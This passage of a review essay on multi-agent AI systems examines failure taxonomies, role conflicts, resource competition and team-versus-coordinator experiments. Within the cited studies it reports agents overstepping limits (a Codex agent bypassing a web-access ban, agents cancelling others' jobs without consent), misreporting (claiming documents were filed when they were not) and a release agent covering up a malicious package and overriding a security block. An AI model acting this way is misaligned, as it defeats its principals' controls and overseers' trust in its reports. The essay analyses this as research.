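Role disobedience makes up only 1.5% of the failures, and the two modes that require a second agent add 2.7%. A third of the failures are classed as "inter-agent misalignment", but the largest mode in that group is a mismatch between reasoning and action, which can occur in a single agent. Verification failures can too. *TRACE*, a study of around 10,000 agent runs, has a category for failures to evaluate the outcome.

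The 1.5% probably understates role conflict, because the labels describe what went wrong, not why. ChatDev, one of the seven frameworks, imitates a software company. Its product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. An annotator could label this as ending too early, although the underlying problem was unclear authority to end a discussion. MAST also has no separate failure mode for a duty held by two agents or by none.

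Newer models change how often some of these failures occur. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that diagnosed faults in computer services. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, the least successful of the three. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of traces, while Gemini never did. Incorrect checking remained a problem even for Gemini, appearing in 66% of its failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, according to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

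But this agent worked alone, so the results don't show whether newer models keep to their roles better in a team. Jha and colleagues also report a share for each of the 14 modes as if they had measured it on their own traces. All 14 figures are identical to MAST's, including 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, which a lone agent can't do. The figures therefore aren't evidence that the shares have stayed the same.

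### Duplicated work and unclaimed work

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created several kinds of role conflict in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In one experiment, an allocator divided a market-research report on a new coffee shop among three workers, and GPT-5 rated the duplication in their work on a scale of 1 to 10. Duplication was higher when the workers could also read the user's original request, which made it easier for each to take on more than its own part. The scores were among the highest, at 6, 7 and 8, when the workers could see the request and it needed only two of them. The allocator could have left the third worker idle but gave it overlapping work.

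Huang and colleagues conclude that moderately ambiguous instructions are the worst kind. Agents follow clear instructions, and they work out their own division of labour when instructions are very vague. When instructions are only moderately ambiguous, the agents' improvising clashes with their assignments. However, the moderately ambiguous request was also the one that needed only two workers, so the surplus worker may explain the result. The test had three runs per condition and measured overlap, not the quality of the report.

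In another experiment, agents left work unclaimed. Three agents each had to choose one of three steps in a project, and the project failed unless every step had exactly one agent after five rounds. When one step was worth 5 points and the other two were worth 1 point each for the same amount of time, all three runs failed. The agents put off claiming the 1-point steps in case another agent took them. Separate rewards gave the agents different goals, but a rule assigning one step to each agent would still have covered every step.

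A third experiment gave a trading team conflicting instructions. Its main objective was to protect the user's capital, and its secondary objective was to follow the user's strategy of never selling. News and prices then turned against the investment. In four of six runs, the team never sold. The main objective should have taken priority, but the work passed from an analyst to a planner to an execution agent, and none of them abandoned the user's rule.

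### When a more capable agent leaves its role

A more capable agent may be more likely to step outside a narrow role, while a weaker one might wait for instructions. The more capable agent can see more ways to reach its objective, notice when its role is limiting it, and do a teammate's job well enough to make taking over worthwhile.

Huang and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse. A Picker moved items from the shelves to a buffer, and a Packer shipped them. Each agent earned 10 points for every operation it completed and lost 0.1 points for every second it was idle. The Packer was faster, so it often ran out of items to pack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Packer took over picking in nine of ten runs, four times from the start. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, it stayed in its role in all ten runs, and in one of them its score fell to −18.8, the penalty for more than three minutes of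 idling.

The difference is large, but comparing two models from different companies can't establish that capability caused it. The agents were instructed to maximise their own scores, and their role names were the only indication of which work to do. The experiment also didn't establish that the takeovers did any harm. Huang and colleagues define role instability as a role change that lowers the team's performance, but they counted every run in which an agent did the other's work, whether or not performance fell.

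Stepping in can also help a badly designed team. Suppose picking an item takes 60 seconds and packing it takes 20. If both agents keep to their roles, they ship 60 items an hour and the Packer is idle two-thirds of the time. If the Packer spends some of its spare time picking, they can ship 90. This works only if two agents can pick at once. In the simulated warehouse, only one could, so a Packer that took over picking would help only if it picked faster than the Picker or the Picker had left the job undone.

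Narrow roles can also suppress useful behaviour. GPT-4o asked what the user meant when Huang and colleagues gave it an ambiguous request directly, but it never asked when it worked as a planner or order parser in a team. In one case, it picked a Springfield for a trip without checking which one the user wanted. The researchers didn't test a single agent with the same role instructions, so the instructions alone might have caused this.

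Whether it helps for one agent to take over another's role depends partly on what the role is for. Some roles only divide labour, so a Packer can pick items without weakening any safeguard. Other roles exist to provide a check. Suppose 10% of an engineer's programs have a serious fault. If an independent reviewer catches 80% of these, only 2% of the programs go out with a serious fault. If the engineer approves its own work and overlooks the same faults, all 10% go out.

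Capable agents sometimes respect the difference between what they can do and what they are authorized to do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude agent that needed approval for a data release. It could have created the approval file itself but left this to the governance agent, explaining that "a sign-off is your instrument, not mine". In another of the paper's tests, no agent was supposed to have web access. An agent running in OpenAI's Codex bypassed this restriction after finding that it could search the web through its model provider's interface, and the team got full marks for a question it should have been unable to answer.

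### Agents that work for different people

MAST assumes that all the agents are trying to complete the same task. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents with different principals, the people or organisations they act for. Each agent had its own files, tools and instructions, which the others couldn't see. From more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, the researchers derived A²-Failures, a taxonomy of 20 failure modes in four groups:

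- **Discovery and delegation:** for example, an agent never contacts a colleague who holds a document it needs.
- **Grounding and consistency:** for example, two parties file different versions of the same agreement.
- **Verification:** for example, an agent notices a contradiction but acts as if it hadn't.
- **Conduct and fidelity:** for example, an agent reveals its principal's private information.

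The researchers compare each failure mode with those in MAST. Five are common to both settings, and six become more severe when agents have separate principals. Seven have no equivalent in MAST, including collusion and inconsistent filings. The other two change their meaning. Withholding information, for instance, is a failure in MAST, but a negotiator may have a duty to withhold its principal's lowest acceptable price. The researchers therefore score the joint result and also judge each agent against its own principal's instructions. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential findings.

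Shekkizhar and colleagues also argue that three MAST modes, including repeated steps, don't arise when each agent keeps its own record. This seems wrong for repeated steps. Sebin and colleagues found them in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful single-agent runs, and some teams in the new study got stuck repeating the same questions.

Many of the failures involved unclear duties or authority. In legal tasks, the lead agent could see a list of colleagues but often contacted them only if the assignment said which documents they held. One lead said its colleagues had "no role in this deliverable". Another reported that a commitment letter was unavailable, although a colleague it had never contacted had it.

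In one software release, unclear authority combined with a difference in goals. A security agent asked whether the program contained a malicious package. The release agent, which had private instructions to cover up the problem, refused to say. The security agent filed a decision to block the release, but the release agent approved it anyway. Despite their different goals, the block would have worked if the release had required the security agent's approval.

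Across 180 runs, the study's contract negotiations scored lower with four agents than with two, whichever model represented the buyer. Agents often claimed to have filed documents when they hadn't. In one case, a specialist reported that terms were "Approved and filed", but its lead found no record of the approval.

The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so these failures aren't confined to older ones. But the researchers designed many scenarios to provoke failures and relied partly on automated labelling. They say the study shows which failures occur, not how common they are.

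### Owners, decision-makers, handovers and checks

Giving each task an explicit owner addresses both duplicated and unclaimed work. In coding tests by Mediratta and colleagues, pairs that did this for disputed code succeeded more often. But the assignments have to suit the work. The coffee-shop allocator named an owner for every part of the report and still created duplication, because it divided two agents' work among three.

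A single decision-maker can resolve conflicts between instructions. Huang and colleagues had groups of three agents with conflicting values negotiate a plan over ten rounds, while a fourth agent summarised the discussion and scored their agreement out of 10. Only one of the three groups reached 8. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, all three groups passed 8 and mostly stayed between 9 and 10. However, that agent was then scoring the success of its own proposals.

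The decision-maker can also be wrong. In one security incident that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, the lead agent isolated the wrong server. An analyst identified the right one and objected, but the lead refused to change its decision. The analyst then entered the wrong server in the official field of its report, although its written explanation named the right one. For decisions like this, the team needs a way to stop or appeal the lead's choice. The software has to enforce it, because otherwise the lead can ignore a "block" message.

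Written handovers help when one agent has information that another needs but doesn't receive. In one sales task, a legal agent approved a discount on condition that future price rises stayed below a limit. The coordinator received the decision but never passed it to the agent that kept the customer records, so the records omitted the condition. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed programs that check each handover for required fields and contradictions. It also checks whether agents stay within their roles, though the published evidence for this is limited.

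Strict formats can also cause failures, because an agent that understands its duty can still stop the team by writing the handover incorrectly. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors by AgentVerse, a framework in which one agent has to list the team's members in a set format. With Qwen2.5-14B, formatting problems caused 53% of the errors on MMLU-Pro and 57% on a set of maths problems.

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on existing teams. The first clarified the agents' instructions. In ChatDev, for example, only the higher-ranking agent could now end a discussion. In AG2, which solved maths problems, the instructions gained a section on checking the answer. The second changed the workflow. ChatDev's agents kept revising a program until the technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment. AG2 gained separate agents for solving, coding and checking, and only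 the checker could end the work.

| Team and test | Original | Clearer instructions | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, writing small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, standard coding exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

ChatDev's largest gain, 15.6 points, is only five more programs out of 32, so chance could explain much of it. Most of its programs still failed after both repairs. In AG2, adding a separate checker did no better than telling the existing agents to check their work, and with GPT-4 it did worse.

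A check is more reliable when it tests the work directly and the team can't skip it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source on its own initiative to test a colleague's factual claim. But when one team handed over a trained model, the procedure required the receiving agent to compare the model's outputs with the expected ones. The first version failed by a wide margin. The team corrected it, and the agent approved the release only after later versions matched exactly.

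*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests checks at three points: when agents receive their roles, when they hand work over and when the team delivers its result. It also argues that checking each part can't replace checking the whole. In the shop, the customer agent may answer politely and the refund agent may pay the right amount, so each passes a review of its work. But if neither has to confirm that the goods came back, only a check of the whole refund will reveal the missing duty.

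## Competition: capable agents with different goals

The sixth premise of the case for adding agents, that they all pursue the same goal, fails when agents act for different principals who want the same scarce thing, such as computing time or a doctor's appointment. These agents can compete without damaging one another's work or stepping outside their duties. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents acting rationally for their principals can still produce poor results for the group. Huang and colleagues call one such failure competitive resource overreach. Each agent requests an amount that makes sense for itself, but the combined requests exceed the system's supply.

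### Ten agents and two servers

Suppose ten agents each have one job to run. At the same moment, each must choose between a server that can take six jobs and one that can take four. Any jobs beyond a server's capacity fail. If m agents choose the larger server, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(10 − m, 4).

With six agents on the larger server and four on the smaller, all ten jobs succeed. If each agent chooses at random, with a 60% chance of picking the larger server, the group completes 8.8 jobs on average. If every agent correctly identifies the larger server and picks it, the group completes six jobs and the smaller server sits idle.

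| Chance that each agent picks the larger server | Average jobs completed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5 |
| 60% | 8.8 |
| 80% | 7.9 |
| 90% | 7.0 |
| 100% | 6.0 |

So ten agents that know nothing about the servers and toss a coin do better than ten that always spot the larger one.

If an agent's nine rivals choose between the servers by tossing coins, picking the larger one is sensible. But if all nine pick the larger server, the agent has a 60% chance of getting its job done there and is certain to succeed on the smaller one. Once the agents have split six and four, none can gain by moving. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) credits Rosenthal with showing in 1973 that games of this kind always have a stable outcome. But the agents can know that a stable split exists without knowing which of them should go where. People cope fairly well with a related problem. In experiments where they decide simultaneously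 whether to enter a market of limited size, the number who enter is close to the efficient level, although individual choices are hard to predict.

Giving the ten agents the common goal of maximising the total wouldn't fully solve the problem. If they are identical, can't communicate and choose independently, they would still complete at most about 8.8 jobs on average. To complete ten, they need something that makes them choose differently, such as assigning each one a different server.

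### A recovered server

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a similar test with language models. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server B took two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, with room for six jobs. But the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed server A as down.

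The agents first had to discover that server A could recover. In a controlled version with 12 unfinished jobs, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents never picked server A in 1,152 choices when the instructions didn't mention this. When the researchers explained the recovery and used a more detailed status report, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents tried server A. But the Haiku groups completed fewer jobs, an average of 6.1 compared with 7.5 for Luna, because they left server B almost unused.

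The researchers then showed every agent the same true record of a job that server A had just completed. Nine jobs remained, with one round left, and the two servers could take eight jobs in total. If nine agents each chose a server independently at random, using the best possible odds, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to server A and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two-thirds of its jobs to the smaller server and completed 4.9. Sol and Opus reasoned longer before choosing, but they crowded server A just as much as Luna and Haiku did.

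Sharing the record still helped Sol a lot, since its groups completed only 2.1 jobs without the record. But accurate information can also make a group do worse. When the researchers cut server A's capacity to three, showing Luna agents the record raised the share choosing server A from 36% to 91% and lowered completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75.

Differences between the agents' prompts helped some models. The researchers added a random number to each prompt without explaining it. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one.

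| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol agents chose server A 160 times out of 216 when the group shared a number and 158 times when the numbers differed. Sol therefore improved because agents in the same group stopped making the same choice. Haiku needed an explicit rule. When the instructions sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to server B and all others to server A, Haiku and Sol followed them exactly and completed 7.46 jobs.

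Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. If n jobs remain, the servers can take a and b jobs per round and there are h rounds left, sending everything to the first server loses

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs. In the ten-agent example, this is four with one round and zero with two, because the four rejected jobs can run in the second round. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly. Its groups lost two jobs in the original test but none when only six jobs remained or when they had an extra round.

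Ezaki and colleagues told each agent to complete its own job and didn't test a common goal. In an earlier experiment, they gave agents a collective loss to avoid and a target participation rate, but agents that shared an identifier still made unanimous choices. This suggests that similarity can cause crowding even without competing goals. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wide range of games. Copies of a model did well when they had to make the same choice, but several models did badly when they had to make different ones. Another obstacle, according to *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), is language models' limited ability to randomise.

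### Does more intelligence worsen the outcome?

Johnson (2026) makes a broader claim in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource with room for C of them. They used models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each model predicted the next demand figure from a list of recent ones, and a program converted the prediction into the probability that the agent would make a request.

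Johnson compared five populations of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, agents made independent random choices. In others, agents used different models, learned from rewards, or both, and in the most sophisticated they could also form groups, called tribes. When the resource had room for fewer than half the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least often. When it had room for more than half, the two most sophisticated populations did best. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps.

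The experiment supports the "can" in the paper's title only in a narrow sense, because "intelligence" here means variety, learning and grouping. No population had more capable models than another. Johnson also programmed the grouping, with rules for how agents gained loyalty to a group and when they defected. Grouping was the most sophisticated of the three features, and sophistication was supposed to hurt when the resource was scarce, yet adding these rules under scarcity reduced overload compared with the same agents without them.

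The simplest population also had an unusual advantage. Johnson set its access rate to C/N, where N is the number of agents, so its average demand always matched the true capacity. The program also used the capacity to calculate the other agents' odds, but without matching their average demand to it. In the most sophisticated population, demand stayed at around three or four agents even when there was room for more.

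Simple coin tosses reproduce the crossover. The table shows how often seven agents would overload the resource if they chose independently.

| How each agent chooses | Room for two | Room for five |
|---|---|---|
| With odds matched to the capacity | 32% | 36% |
| By tossing a fair coin | 77% | 6% |

Agents tossing fair coins have no intelligence, yet they do much worse when the resource is scarce and much better when it is plentiful, because about half of them make a request whatever the capacity is. With room for five, their overload rate is low, but they waste some capacity, leaving more than one place empty on average. The ratio of capacity to population clearly matters, but a crossover near one half doesn't show that intelligence caused it.

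Johnson also reports that some agents profit while the system fails, but the scoring counts an agent as a winner if it holds back during an overload. With room for only one agent, members of one group won 84% of the time while the resource was overloaded in 92% of rounds, so most of their wins must have come from rounds when they held back.

For evidence on larger models, the paper cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026). When four agents shared a resource with room for two, models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would do so in 31.25%.

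These figures are weak evidence that capability caused the difference. The study had 43 runs, with three or four agents in each, and did not test whether the gap between large and small models was statistically significant. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. In runs with three large-model agents and room for one, overload was 25% when all the agents were told to be cautious and 89% when all were told to be optimistic. A different mix of personalities could therefore produce the whole 19-point gap.

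Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% figure. Mori and Johnson sorted agents into three types. In one set of four-agent runs with large models, 19 of the 20 agents belonged to a type that took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. There is room for two agents, so an overload involves at least three of the four. If overloads happened in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54% of rounds. If the 72.5% figure comes from the same runs, it and the 21% figure can't both be right.

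### When most agents run the best model

A better test is to vary how many agents run the stronger model while keeping the prompt the same. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) did this with the Minority Game, in which agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. The agents could see which side had won recently.

Suppose weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and stronger agents notice the lean and choose the other side with probability q. In a large population, the two groups balance when the share of stronger agents is

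f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the threshold is 25%. The stronger agents win 80% of the time below it, but only 20% of the time above it if they keep following the same rule, because they become the crowd they are trying to avoid. They could keep a smaller advantage by splitting between the two sides, but each would have to accept losing some rounds.

Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. A single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage over the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents the advantage was gone, and with six the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. The advantage disappeared when Pro agents made up about 13% of the group, close to the predicted 14%, although the prediction had a wide uncertainty range of 7% to 25%.

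The result with six agents doesn't require much cleverness on either side, because six of 11 agents that choose alike form a majority and lose whatever the others do. Chong and colleagues ran a control in which the shared rule ignored the crowd, and it produced the same reversal, so it is unclear how much the Pro agents were exploiting the weaker model's habits. Giving each agent a private random number didn't restore the advantage, because few choices followed the number.

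The study measures one model's advantage over another, not how well the whole group does. But it shows why a principal who gains by upgrading first may gain nothing once competitors have upgraded too.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The largest test of agents with different principals is *Worse Together* by Paliskara and colleagues, which includes the shared-budget scenarios where some agents killed other researchers' jobs. It tested Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Qwen3.8-Max in 77 scenarios across four environments, though not every model ran in every environment. Paliskara and colleagues are turning 74 of the scenarios, from all the environments except the merge queue, into a benchmark called MAMUBench.

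Each scenario compares a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Agents can message each other in some teams, but not in silent teams. The table shows results for coordinators and for teams with messages.

| Environment and score | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget (value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
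| Merge queue (value of code changes released, as a share of the best possible) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistants (one user's specific request honoured) | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The coordinator sees every user's request from the start, while a team agent initially sees only its own user's request. The gap between them therefore combines the effects of separate goals, missing information and divided responsibility. Teams also sometimes did better than coordinators, as with GPT-5.6 Sol in five of the 25 shared-budget scenarios.

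In one scenario, four researchers, each with their own agent, shared an overnight budget of 100 million tokens, but their jobs needed 288 million. All the jobs started automatically, and if nobody intervened, the budget would run out after about five hours with every job roughly a third done. Unfinished work scored nothing, so the agents had to stop some jobs early. One researcher had said that their work could wait until Friday, and another had described theirs as routine, but each had told only their own agent.

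Without messages, teams achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messages helped, but many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger teams scored lower, and the researchers linked this to low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished.

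The scenarios for four, eight and sixteen users were different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size. The simulation may also have discouraged participation. Agents took turns on a shared clock, and when one agent chose to wait, time passed for all of them. In a large team, much of the night may have passed before some agents had their first turn.

Sonnet 5 agents cancelled other users' jobs without consent about once every two runs, less often than the GPT and Qwen agents, and Opus 5 agents never did. Group scores were usually higher when such cancellations happened, so this restraint may have lowered the group's score. A rule about who may cancel which jobs could remove the need to choose between efficiency and consent.

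The researchers tried adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the team without a lead at every size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, these teams beat the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. However, every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's request ended "Do your best for everyone". This clearer instruction may explain some of the lead's advantage over the coordinator.

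In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients called when the clinic was fully booked, and agents had to move routine appointments to make room. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent came from several callers. For example, a man taking warfarin, a blood thinner, called to postpone a routine blood test. His daughter, speaking to another agent about her inhaler, mentioned that he had just started an antibiotic. Together, these facts meant he needed the test that day.

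For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams missed in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often booked the patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. On comparable runs, Opus 5 teams that could send messages succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for silent teams. The silent agents could still share information through patient notes.

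Better instructions removed the shortfall. The researchers told agents not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day booking, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before doing anything else. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%. But the coordinators didn't receive these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team would beat a coordinator with equally good instructions. The choice of scenarios, however, favored the coordinators, because the researchers had selected ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well.

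Groups of agents acting as personal assistants placed a shared food order or booked a trip. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease had left a note asking the team not to spend its budget on an expensive gluten-free meal for him, since two cheap side dishes would do. His agent had to pass this on before a colleague's agent placed the order.

Agents usually passed such requests on, but often too late. In 94% to 99% of completed runs across the four models tested, the request had been sent to the agent that completed the order or booking, but that agent had received it in only 47% to 67%. A similar delay occurred in the coding teams whose members didn't read messages until after they had started editing.

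The researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without any change. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. A lead can help when nobody is setting priorities, but it can fail to read a message as easily as any other agent.

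### Are different goals to blame?

Agents with different goals sometimes cooperate. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity in two standard games, one about sharing a network and the other a Cournot game, in which rival firms decide how much to produce. Cooperation between such firms usually means producing less to keep prices high, so it may be good for the agents' principals but bad for the firms' customers. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), however, cites GovSim, a test in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource, and experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation.

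The merge queue in *Worse Together* tests the sixth premise more directly, because the paper tried giving the agents a common goal. Four users each wanted a code change released before a deadline, but there wasn't enough testing time for all four. The table shows averages over three scenarios.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 92% | 93% |
| Team | 81% | 78% |
| Team told to treat the four changes as one release | 84% | 80% |
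| Team told the release manager's order of priority | 96% | 83% |
| Team with a lead, told the order and to drop the last change | 97% | 97% |

Giving the agents a common goal raised the scores by only two or three points. Telling them which changes mattered most helped Opus 5 much more. Sonnet 5 agents needed a further instruction to give up the last change. The teams seem to have lost more from having no agreed priorities and no agent willing to yield than from having different goals.

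The test has limits. The ordinary team's instructions already told agents to release the most valuable set of changes, so the common goal wasn't entirely new to them. Each agent still had a user who wanted a particular change released. The arrangements that included the manager's order had only about five runs per scenario, and the coordinator never saw that order.

Adding a lead without further guidance lowered the team's score in the hardest scenario from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5.

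## Whether better models and joint training remove the losses

The two main views differ on whether better models will remove these losses. The first holds that the losses are temporary because developers have mostly trained models to work alone. It assumes that working with other agents is a separate skill that better training would teach. The second holds that better models will make teams less useful, because a better single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, while messages and duplicated work still cost money. Some losses also come from how a team divides information, work and authority, and these would affect any model.

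Both views could be right. Training might make agents much better at working together while single agents improve so fast that fewer tasks need a team.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest reported success of an AI team is in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that, under the equations for fluid motion, a fluid that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. This settles a question that had been open for about 90 years. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

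At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 41 years to write that much, so a team can search more widely in a few days than a single agent could. But OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent, a smaller group, or 10,000 agents that couldn't exchange messages, so the result doesn't show how much the agents gained from working together. The closest comparison is a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours.

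The task also suited a team unusually well because mathematicians and computers can check a proof step by step, which makes a right answer easier to recognise than in most other work. OpenAI's researchers did some of the coordinating themselves. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, and used Codex to pass the most useful findings between groups. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

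Anthropic does report a single-agent baseline for its research system, in which a lead agent sends subagents to search the web. According to *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents beat the team's strongest member, Opus 4, working alone by 90.2% on an internal test. If this is a relative gain on a scale of 0 to 100, the single agent scored at most 53, which left much room for improvement. Anthropic found that such teams did especially well on questions with many independent parts, such as naming the board members of every company in an industry. The token budgets probably differed too, since ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* links the gain strongly to token use.

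### Training a model to run a team

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has trained a model specifically to direct other agents. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describe an orchestrator that creates subagents and gives them work to do in parallel. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward has three parts:

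λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result).

The first part rewards creating subagents, because orchestrators in training often do all the work themselves. On its own, it would encourage them to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

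Training also limits the number of "critical steps". At each stage, these are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and ten subagents take ten each, the team has used 11 critical steps but 101 steps in total. The limit therefore encourages the team to finish quickly, but not to take fewer steps overall.

On WideSearch, which tests gathering many facts from the web, the team scored 79.0, compared with 72.8 for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the *Kimi K2.5* model card lists 60.6 for a single agent and 78.4 for the team, a larger gain. But a single agent that discarded old material when its record grew too long scored 74.9, so most of that gain was possible without a team. According to Kimi's announcement, the orchestrator in this test could take 15 steps and each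 subagent 100, so a team with 20 subagents could take more than 2,000.

These comparisons don't include a team with an untrained orchestrator, so they don't show how much the training helped. Only the orchestrator learned, while the subagents were fixed earlier versions of the model, so the method also isn't fully joint training. When a whole team learns at once, it is hard to tell how much each agent contributed to a result, and training can become unstable.

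Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of trained orchestration. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models to coordinate, so outsiders can't tell how much training explains their results. Among 84 works, Zhang found no published method that explicitly uses reinforcement learning to teach a team when to stop. Cemri and colleagues found that not recognising when to stop was among the most common failures they recorded.

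Better models seem to be better orchestrators. In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), ten models directed subagents from the same pool on eight kinds of task. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or do the tasks themselves. Their average scores ranged from 25.2 for a small Qwen model to 50.5 for GPT-5.4. They were generally worst at combining the subagents' results. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 23.8 alone and 33.1 as an orchestrator, but at downloading batches of files it scored 40.1 alone and 34.3 with a team.

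### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether working together is a separate skill. They gave 32 models small mazes under three conditions. In the first, a single agent saw the whole maze. In the second, a single agent received two maps, each with about half the squares hidden, that together showed everything. In the third, two copies of the model received one map each and had to agree on every move. The score was

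(a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go at the end. If the shortest route is eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75.

About half the models scored almost perfectly when given the whole maze. Splitting the maze into two maps significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models, but nearly all did significantly worse in pairs. Many models could therefore combine the two maps when working alone but not by talking with a partner. Often the two agents hadn't agreed on what their words meant. In one case, a Grok 3 agent gave coordinates as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row.

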